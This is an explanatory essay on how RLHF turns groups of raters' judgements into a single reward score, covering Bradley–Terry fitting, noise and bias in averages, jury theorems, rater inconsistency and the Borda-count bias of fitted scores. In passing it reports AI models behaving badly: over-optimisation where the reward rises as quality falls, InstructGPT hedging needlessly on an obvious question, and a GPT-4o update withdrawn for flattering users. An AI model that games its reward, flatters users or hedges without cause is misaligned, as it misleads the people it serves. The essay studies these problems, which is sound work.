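# Defining "better" as a group's average judgement, and what happens when an algorithm optimises for it

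## What it means to define "better" by a group's average

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. People compare or score a sample of outputs, a program turns their judgements into one number per output, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs get higher numbers. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and developers still use it as one of several training stages. RLHF defines one output as better than another if a particular group of people, on average, judges it to be better.

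*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) prints two summaries of a post from the forum site Reddit side by side. In the post, a 20-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow, at the beach. He is nervous, excited and a bit scared, and he wants tips. The first summary, written by a person, says that he is going on a first date after three years in a relationship, is terrified, and wonders what to bring. The second, written by a language model, says that he is cycling to the beach for his first ever date, feels a bit nervous and excited, and would like advice. Suppose that a hundred people rate each summary from 1 to 7, and that the first averages 4.6 and the second 5.1. Under the rule, the second summary is better, even if thirty of the hundred preferred the first, perhaps for good reasons.

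The hundred people are the reference group, and each is a rater (often "annotator" or "labeler" in papers). The pooled score is the number that combines their judgements.

### Why designers ask people at all

Nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a robot that has to scramble an egg. The formula would have to start from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without properly scrambling the egg. People can still recognise a scrambled egg, so the researchers relied on human judgement. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers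 saw no clear way to write a formula by hand.

A formula did exist for summaries. ROUGE, a standard automatic metric, measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a summary written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with their raters about 57% of the time on outputs from models that had only imitated human summaries, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on the better summaries from a model trained with human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason: judgements of quality draw on tacit knowledge and on trade-offs that people can make but cannot spell out.

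### From sampled outputs to a trained model

The process starts with sampling prompts and answers. For the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers and collected four to nine answers to each.

Raters then judge the answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better but not by how much. Christiano and colleagues had found that people give comparisons more easily than numerical scores in some domains. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on the method that almost everyone now trains on comparisons. Some interfaces also record how strongly the rater prefers an answer (an early one at Anthropic had an eight-point scale), but developers usually reduce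 this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Pooling is less direct in practice than in the example of a hundred people and two summaries. To save money, OpenAI had most of the InstructGPT comparisons judged by only one contractor each. The researchers then pooled the judgements by fitting one model to all the comparisons at once, without computing an average for any answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against reading the result as a neutral "human preference", because it depends on how designers sampled the pairs and which statistical model they fitted. In an idealised case, the resulting ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average rate of winning against the others.

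The thing that the researchers fit is a reward model: a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, a prediction of the pooled score for answers that nobody has rated. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer. To get from comparisons to numbers they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

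$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 70 of the hundred raters prefer the second summary to the first, the gap that reproduces this split is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90–10 split gives about 2.2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

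Only the difference between two scores has a meaning. Scores of 1.85 and 1.00 predict a 70–30 split, as do scores of 101.85 and 101.00. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it at the average score of the human-written summaries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score is also not the probability that the answer is correct. A developer who wants that probability has to add a separate calibration step.

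The InstructGPT paper reports that reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a contractor's choice roughly as well as another contractor's choice did.

The last step is to search for outputs with high scores. The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. When n = 1, this is the same as ordinary sampling, and a larger n means more optimisation pressure. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the early systems whose developers filtered samples with a reward model.

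RLHF proper goes further and changes the model itself, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable in the first place. Designers want to limit how far the model moves, and they measure the distance by the KL divergence between the trained model's output probabilities, π, and those of the starting model, π₀:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Suppose a starting model can write only our two summaries, each with a probability of 50%. If training changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If training leaves them unchanged, the divergence is zero. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to stop the model from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close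 to those the reward model was trained on.

How strongly the model favours higher-scoring outputs depends on β. The optimal model under this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With a gap of 0.85 and β = 1, the model writes the favoured summary 70% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With β = 0.1, the odds become about 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never writes the summary that 30% of raters preferred. Halpern and colleagues note that small errors in the scores grow in the same way, and enough optimisation pressure leads to over-optimisation, where the score still rises while quality falls.

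Developers now train models on other targets as well as human judgements. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes recipes in which developers train models on mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can check. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, ends with a stage that mixes such checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Human judgements still set the target where no program can check the answer.

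### The learned score, the real average and the verdict on reflection

"What humans prefer" can mean any of three quantities. The learned score is the number the reward model assigns to an output. The group's real average is what one would get by asking every member of the reference group to judge that output. The group's verdict on reflection is what the same people would say with more time, more information or some experience of the consequences.

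The learned score can differ from the real average even when the raters do their job perfectly. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries. When the edit made a summary shorter, a separate set of human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model favoured length more than its own raters did. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) recounts a proof of a more extreme case, in which a reward model limited to a weighted sum of features can, even after optimal training, score B above A when every rater prefers A.

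The group's real average judgement can also differ from what its members would decide on reflection, and better statistics will not fix that. The summary that calls the young man terrified is short and vivid, so a rater in a hurry may well pick it. On rereading the post, the same rater may notice that he was "a bit scared" and also excited, and change their mind. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, treats this as an inversion problem, because we cannot simply work out what people want from what they choose. Its example is a smart pantry that records a man eating crisps whenever they are in reach, and infers that he wants more crisps. Raters' choices can similarly differ from what they want, because raters get tired over a long session and react to how the interface frames the question. A product-scale example came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew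 an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering.

Of the three, only the learned score is practical to compute millions of times, so the algorithm optimises that one. Developers can measure the real average on a sample of outputs if they pay for it. They would have to make a special effort to get the verdict on reflection.

Failures can enter at every step. Raters cannot reward an answer that no model produced. A reward model has to generalise from the sampled answers, prompts and raters to all the others, as Halpern and colleagues stress. An early error can also persist through every later step. For example, InstructGPT often hedged. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it listed factors and possible outcomes, though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had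 told raters to reward epistemic humility, so the raters tended to reward answers that hedged, and the reward model picked up the pattern. If they are right, the hedging arose even though everyone involved did roughly what they were supposed to do.

### Evidence of quality, or the definition of it

Whether the pumpkin answer counts as a failure depends on whether one treats the group's average as evidence about which output is better or as the definition of "better". The arithmetic is the same either way, which is probably why the two views are so easy to confuse.

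Someone who treats the average as evidence believes that there is a fact about quality, that raters measure it, and that their disagreement is mostly noise. Stiennon and colleagues openly take this view. They define a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to a reader who sees only the summary, and the standard is their own judgement; they hired raters because they lacked the time to do all the comparisons themselves. They also kept checking the raters, who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In an earlier project using the same method, raters had approved summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues treated this as a fault in the ratings and responded with closer training and supervision, which makes sense only if a group can be wrong. Anyone who takes this view has to say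 what the quality is and have some way of assessing it other than the ratings.

Someone who defines "better" as the group's average judgement gives up the idea that the group could be mistaken. If most of the hundred prefer the summary with "terrified" in it, it is the better summary. They must instead defend the choice of group, the question put to it and the rule for pooling the answers. Ouyang and colleagues come close to this position. They write that they align a model to a "specific human reference group", mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, and don't claim that these are the right people to ask. Forty other contractors might have given "better" a different meaning, and neither group would be wrong. The meaning depends just as much on the question. OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first during training, then asked raters to put truthfulness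 and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so under this definition the project used two different meanings of "better".

Neither view covers every case. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the example of a person who asks who the president of South Africa is and prefers the model answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" to "Jacob Zuma". A majority for Zuma would not have made him president, so here the ratings can only be evidence. Lambert opens his lecture by asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and here it is hard to see what the ratings could be evidence of except what readers like. Halpern and colleagues argue that the usual pipeline treats ratings as evidence in both cases, as if raters were interchangeable observers of one truth. That has worked well on tasks where raters mostly agree. Where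 they disagree about values, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) holds that training compresses their different judgements into one objective rather than discovering a uniquely correct score.

Most answers that people want from a chatbot are partly matters of fact and partly matters of taste, so researchers sometimes treat the average preference as the definition of "better" and sometimes judge it against another standard. Ouyang and colleagues use their raters' preferences as the main measure of success, but they also test the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known true answers. That test would be pointless if preferences alone determined which answer was better. They also appeal to a standard outside the average when they say that aligning a model to the average rater may be undesirable where raters disagree, for instance on text that mainly affects a minority.

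A middle position is to define "better" as what the group would judge after reflection, and to treat its first reactions as evidence of that judgement. The group's first reactions can then be wrong by its own standard, without appeal to an outside authority. But someone has to decide how much time and what information reflection requires, and members of the group may still disagree afterwards.

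## What averaging removes from ratings and what it keeps

A group's average comes out of individual ratings, and a single rating mixes several things together. Write rater i's score for answer j as

$$x_{ij} = q_j + b_j + t_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here q is the answer's quality, and b is shared bias, an error that most raters make in the same direction. Personal taste, t, is the difference between this rater's settled opinion of the answer and the group's. Noise, e, is the part of the rating that would change if the same person rated the same answer again.

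Suppose an answer deserves a 6 out of 10. It is long, and raters tend to give long answers half a point too much. One rater also likes bullet points, which the answer has, and adds another point. But the rater is at the end of a shift and misreads a paragraph, and so takes off two points. The recorded rating is 5.5.

Someone who defines "better" as the group's average can merge q and b into a single term.

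### What happens to each part

Averaging does nothing to quality or to shared bias, because both are the same in every rating of the answer. Noise shrinks. If the raters' slips are independent, their variances add, so the average of n slips has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one slip. With σ = 2 on a ten-point scale and a shared bias of 0.5, the error in the average looks like this (leaving taste aside for the moment):

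| Raters | Noise left in the average | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Beyond 16 raters, most of the error is bias, so adding more raters reduces the total very little.

A bias that raises every answer's rating by the same half point doesn't change the ranking, but a bias that favours some answers over others can. Suppose a short answer has a true quality of 6.0 and a long one has a true quality of 5.8, and raters overrate only the long one, by 0.5. If one rater scores each answer and the noise follows a bell curve, the worse answer gets the higher score about 54% of the time. Adding raters makes this mistake more likely. The worse answer wins about 86% of the time with 100 raters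 for each answer, and almost always with 1,000.

Like noise, taste averages out. It is measured as a departure from the group's average, so it sums to zero over the whole group. A random sample of raters leaves some taste in the average, and this remainder shrinks as more people rate, but not as each person rates more times. Suppose tastes have a standard deviation of 1.5. A hundred people rating once each leave 0.15 of taste in the average, while ten people rating ten times each leave 0.47, even though both arrangements cut the noise to 0.2. Averaging also removes the spread of tastes, so an answer that everybody scores 5 gets the same average as one that half the group scores 2 and the other half 8.

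### An ox and a jury

The classic success story for averages is a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards, discarded 13 defective ones and put the remaining 787 guesses in order. He reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the middle guess was 1,207 lb and the ox weighed 1,198 lb, so the middle guess was 0.8% too high.

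Those figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found a middle guess of 1,208 lb and a true weight of 1,197 lb. Galton had apparently copied the weight down wrongly, noticed that his subtraction no longer worked, and changed the wrong number to fix it. The mean guess was 1,197 lb, exactly the true weight. Galton left it out of the article and supplied it three weeks later, after a reader asked for it.

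This is roughly what the decomposition predicts when guesses are noisy but share no bias. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so the standard error of their mean was 62 divided by the square root of 787, or about 2.2 lb, and we would expect the mean to be within a few pounds of the truth. If the animal's shape had made everyone guess 50 lb too high, the mean would have been about 50 lb too high, however many people guessed.

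Galton preferred the median to the mean, and Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give reasons to agree with him. A mean has a clear meaning only if the steps of the scale are equal. This is true of weights in pounds but doubtful for ratings, where moving from 1 to 2 may be a bigger change than moving from 6 to 7. A median only requires that the ratings can be put in order. It is also less affected by wild guesses and exaggeration. A rater who thinks the others are too harsh can raise the mean by exaggerating their rating to 10, but this doesn't raise the median. The median doesn't remove shared bias, though, because if every rating goes up by half a point, so does the median.

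For yes-or-no questions the standard result is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces it to the Marquis de Condorcet, who considered voters who are each right with the same probability p, above one half, and whose errors are independent. A majority of them is then more likely to be right than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when all three are (0.6³ = 0.216) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which makes 64.8%. With 101 voters the sum runs over every possible majority:

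$$P = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives a probability of about 0.02 that the group is right, and adding voters lowers that probability further.

Independence matters as much as competence. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if they have seen the same misleading evidence or share the same assumptions. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where something misleads them all. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, as before. But a majority vote among 101 of them now gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it is right 75% of the time instead of 98%, and adding more voters will not raise that.

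### Whether ratings of answers meet the conditions

So the good results depend on a fact to estimate, independent errors and no common bias. Galton's contest came close to meeting all three conditions. The ox had a weight that did not depend on anyone's guess. Galton noted that the guesses were "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory", and that the prize gave people a reason to try. The crowd was also skilled. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most of the entrants were probably butchers, farmers and others who judged the weight of cattle as part of their job.

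Ratings of chatbot answers fit Condorcet's jury theorem less well. According to Liu and colleagues, the usual statistical model assumes that every answer has an unobserved quality score, which people's choices reveal imperfectly. That is reasonable for the question about South Africa's president, but much less so for the goldfish poems. Jury theorems need a correct answer that exists independently of the voting, and judgements of taste may have none, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who defines "better" as whatever the group prefers on average cannot use the theorem as support, because under that definition the group has nothing to find out except its own preference.

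The raters' independence is also doubtful. Raters on one project read the same answers under the same instructions, and an instruction can push all of them the same way. OpenAI's advice to reward humility, for example, may have led its raters to favour hedging. Their competence is doubtful too when they judge a tax question or a proof outside their field, where they may be closer to the voter who is right 40% of the time than to the butcher.

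### Whether there is a preference to measure

All of this assumes that raters have opinions about the answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't, and that researchers should check whether they do before considering how to combine their responses. The argument draws on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same political question months apart had no view on it and gave what amounted to random answers.

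Ghafouri and colleagues divide rater responses into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- A constructed preference is an opinion that a person assembles on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and then 54 from the same rater, perhaps because it looked balanced one time and evasive the other.
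- A measurement artefact comes from confusion or inattention, as when a rater gave 47 to a reply that merely repeated the user's question, and 1 to the same reply on another occasion.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, which may still wobble a little.

The examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because the researchers picked only inconsistent cases, these counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall. The researchers also assigned the labels partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that sort of content, so a greeting was almost certain to be classed as a non-attitude.

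In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, the researchers looked for pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. One pair concerned reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses. About 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out, and the group's averages were 48.2 and 49.3. Another pair concerned overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. About 24% of raters scored those versions more than 30 points apart, but mostly in the same direction, so the averages over some 90 people were 79.6 and 64.7. The app pair shows noise, which averaging removes, while the reactor pair looks like shared bias, which averaging keeps, unless the two reactor requests really do differ in harm. The researchers judged that they don't, but concede that reasonable people could disagree.

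To study the effect on pooled labels they needed a number for each rater. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and for every theme in which a rater had scored at least five requests they computed

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of that rater's scores picked at random}}$$

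If a rater's scores have a variance of 200 within a theme and 800 across randomly chosen items, the ratio is 0.25, and the rater seems to have a definite view of that theme. A ratio near 1 means the scores vary about as widely within the theme as across random items. Most raters had ratios below 1, and the inconsistent ones did not form a separate group. Age, politics and other background variables barely predicted the ratio, so a company could not use them to hire consistent raters.

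The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. If inconsistency were pure noise, the two halves should have had about the same average. The researchers then simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. The paper's headline figure is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of the majority labels.

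The 13-point gap is evidence that pooled harm scores depend on which raters we trust, but it does not show that the consistent raters are right.

Besides steadiness, the ratio measures how much a rater separates mild requests from severe ones, so a rater who marks every request about animal cruelty as very harmful gets a low ratio. Using any random half of the raters would also flip some borderline verdicts, so the counts of 17 and 11 overstate the effect of inconsistency by an unknown amount. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

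### Noise, ambiguity or a difference in values

When two raters disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, they may have understood the question differently, or they may want different things. A single round of ratings cannot separate these explanations. Asking the same person again helps, because random errors vary between occasions, while settled values mostly stay the same.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistently people repeat their own judgements. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers responded by testing their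 models only on the "much better" pairs.

With self-agreement at 68%, two people can often disagree even when they have the same preferences. Suppose a person picks the answer they lean towards with probability p each time. Their answers in two sittings then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p = 0.8 (ignoring ties and treating all pairs as equally hard). Two different people who lean the same way with the same strength would also match only 68% of the time. So the labelers in the 2020 summarisation study, who agreed on 66.9% of comparisons, may not have differed in values at all. To tell whether they did, one would have to know how often each labeler agreed with themselves on that task.

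People are sometimes more consistent than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order, and no repeated score moved by more than one point. But they were rating how similar the two responses were, which is probably easier to judge consistently than which one is better.

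Some disagreement is only about whether two answers are close enough to call a tie. Five people judged 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and in 63% of the cases where two of them differed, one had called a tie and the other had preferred one answer. The researchers had dropped a sixth person, who agreed with the other five less than they agreed among themselves. That makes sense if the sixth person was careless, but if they had different tastes, dropping them removed the only evidence of those tastes.

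Agreement also depends on the subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.348 on the arts. This is consistent with people agreeing more where they can check facts, but we can't tell from these scores whether the arts experts had different tastes or just found the choices harder.

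Ambiguity is hard to detect because repeating the question does not expose it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each rater can apply their own reading consistently, so they will seem to have different values when they have actually answered different questions. Researchers can check for this by asking about each quality separately, or by interviewing raters about what they took the word to mean, and seeing whether the disagreement goes away.

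Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tried to rule out carelessness in another way. They used a dataset in which three people labelled each social media post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that decided their choice. Of the test-set posts without a unanimous label, 42.6% were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Raters who disagreed in this way often highlighted much the same words, sometimes exactly the same ones, and their highlights overlapped about as much as those of raters who agreed. They had evidently read the post, and seem to have disagreed about where offensive speech becomes hate speech. The study cannot show whether this was because of their values or because the labels were vague, and with three raters per post, some of the splits may still be careless errors.

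Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats would measure noise directly. If a rater's two scores for the same answer typically differ by 2.8 points, the noise in one score is 2.8/√2, or about 2, and any further spread between raters must come from taste or from different readings of the question. Repeats will not reveal a shared bias, however, because someone who overrates long answers the first time will probably do so again. Detecting such a bias requires a comparison with something other than the ratings, such as a known fact or an edit that makes an answer longer without making it better.

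## How pooled comparisons become a single score

The last section averaged numerical ratings, but developers mostly collect comparisons and fit a Bradley–Terry model to them. The fitted scores put answers in roughly the same order as average ratings would if raters want the same thing and disagree only because of random mistakes. If they want different things, the two orders can differ, however many comparisons are collected. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted score ranks answers by their Borda count, the average rate at which an answer wins against the others.

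### What the fitted score ranks by

The proof starts from hidden context, the researchers' term for anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model isn't given. The obvious example is the rater's identity, but it also includes the instructions they were following and carelessness. The reward model therefore has to give one score to an answer that different people value differently.

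Take four answers and two equally large camps of raters:

| Answer | Value to A's supporters | Value to B's supporters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1/2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2/3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1/3 |

Each rater picks the answer they value more. Answer C wins half the votes against A, from B's supporters, and half the votes against B, from A's supporters. Everyone prefers C to D, so C's Borda count is (½ + ½ + 1)/3, or two thirds. A and B each win only their own camp's votes in every comparison, so each has a Borda count of one half. The Borda count therefore ranks C first, even though A and B have the highest average value.

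Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that the fitted score sides with the Borda count. If û(a) is the fitted score of answer a, and BC(a) is its Borda count, then for any two answers

$$\hat u(a) > \hat u(b) \iff \mathrm{BC}(a) > \mathrm{BC}(b)$$

To see why, consider when the fitting stops. It adjusts the scores until no small change would make the recorded choices more probable. For answer a, that happens when

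$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and p(a, c) is the share of raters who prefer a to c. The left side is the number of wins predicted for a from the scores, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Adding half a win to both sides, as if each answer had also tied with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of the score for every answer. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

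In the example, the fit gives C a score of 0.53, A and B a score of 0, and D a score of −0.53. These scores predict that 63% of raters prefer C to A, but only 50% do, and that 74% prefer C to D, but everyone does. The errors cancel when C's win rates against A, B and D are added, because the predicted total, 0.63 + 0.63 + 0.74, equals C's actual total of two wins out of three.

The equation is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results, and several people, including Bradley and Terry, later rediscovered it. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what it implies when answers take the place of players and the judges disagree.

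The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *Aggregation* warns that real projects often show raters more of some kinds of answer than others, or send different pairs to different pools of raters, and that the link to the Borda count may then fail. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO also favours answers in order of their Borda count.

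### Why the compromise wins

No rater ranks C first or last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count rewards broad acceptability over deep support, and they report the classic complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. Under strong optimisation, the model writes C almost every time, and the raters get an average value of about 4 when they could have had 5.

Shirali and colleagues give a similar example about summaries. One third of users love long summaries, one third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. The medium summary still narrowly comes first, winning 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. The margin is small because these simulated users choose with some randomness.

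The choice of C is defensible because it leaves nobody with 0, and someone who cares about the worst-off raters might well prefer it to A or B. Halpern and colleagues mention Nash welfare, which multiplies people's satisfaction instead of adding it. By that standard C scores 4 × 4 = 16, and A and B score 0. But the Borda count doesn't pick C for these reasons. If C were worth only 0.2 to everyone and D only 0.1, every rater would make the same choices as before, so C would still come first, with an average value of 0.2 against 5 for A and B.

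### Why the other answers matter

Removing D, which no one ranks first, leaves A, B and C tied, because each wins exactly half the votes in every remaining comparison. No rater has changed their mind about any of the three. C was ahead only because of its results against D.

Voting theorists say that a rule like this violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Average value does not have this problem, because the average for A depends only on how people value A. Fitted scores depend on which answers the starting model produced, and language models produce many near-copies. If D is put back and the model also wrote two clumsy paraphrases of A, which every rater places just below A, then A beats both paraphrases every time and still gets half the votes against B, C and D. A's Borda count rises to 70% and C's falls to 60%, so adding the two paraphrases moves A ahead of C.

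Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, demonstrated the effect with the prompt "Describe Paris". They had GPT-4o-mini write the descriptions and also play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored romantic descriptions highest. After the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, a model trained the same way scored descriptions of art highest. They built the example to show that this can happen, and they say it isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

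Their fix weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies therefore share one answer's weight, and when A and its two paraphrases do so, C is ahead again. In the Paris experiment, adding the duplicates barely changed the weighted scores. Someone still has to decide what counts as "close", and the weights don't correct for D, which is not a near-copy.

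The scores also depend on how often each answer appears in comparisons. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user disagree about two answers, and a third answer makes up 2% of the answers sampled. Raising its share to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so a shortage of data can't explain the reversal.

The options in that example are nearly tied, so the researchers also looked at real opinions. They took 1,519 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much each political group valued each option, and computed the Borda ranking under different sampling shares. For 306 of the questions (20%), some choice of shares changed the ranking, and for 136 (9%) it changed which option came first. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was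 enough. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, "not too likely" came first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. The 20% is at most a rough guide, because survey options differ from chatbot answers and the values come from a statistical model of the responses. It does suggest that a sizeable minority of rankings depend on the sampling shares, though most are stable.

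### When a mild majority outvotes a strong minority

With only two answers the Borda count is a simple majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. It asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of customers come from high-income families and find the information a small nuisance, so that they lose 1 point of value by seeing it. The other 20% gain 10, because they may not otherwise learn how to afford college. The average effect of showing it is

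$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = 1.2$$

It is better on average to show the information, but 80% of customers vote against it, so the answer that omits it gets the higher fitted score. The result would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 instead of 10.

Proposition 3.5 of the paper explains where the strength of feeling goes. It rewrites the Borda count as

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a, z))\big]$$

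The term u(a, z) is the value that rater z places on answer a. The function F_z converts this value into a rank, which is the share of all answers that the rater values less, counting ties as half. The Borda count averages these ranks over raters, while average value uses u(a, z) directly. Among A's supporters in the earlier example, value drops from 10 to 4 between A and C and from 4 to 3 between C and D, but each drop is one step in rank.

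If a rater's values follow a bell curve, an answer one standard deviation above their average gets a rank of 0.84, and an answer three standard deviations above gets 0.999. Tripling the strength of the preference adds only 0.16. This is bad for the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a system that gave full weight to strong feelings could end up serving whoever had the most extreme ones. The figure of 1.2 also depends on the assumption that we can measure one student's gain and another's annoyance on the same scale. Using ranks avoids that comparison, but it treats a nuisance and a lost college place as equally important.

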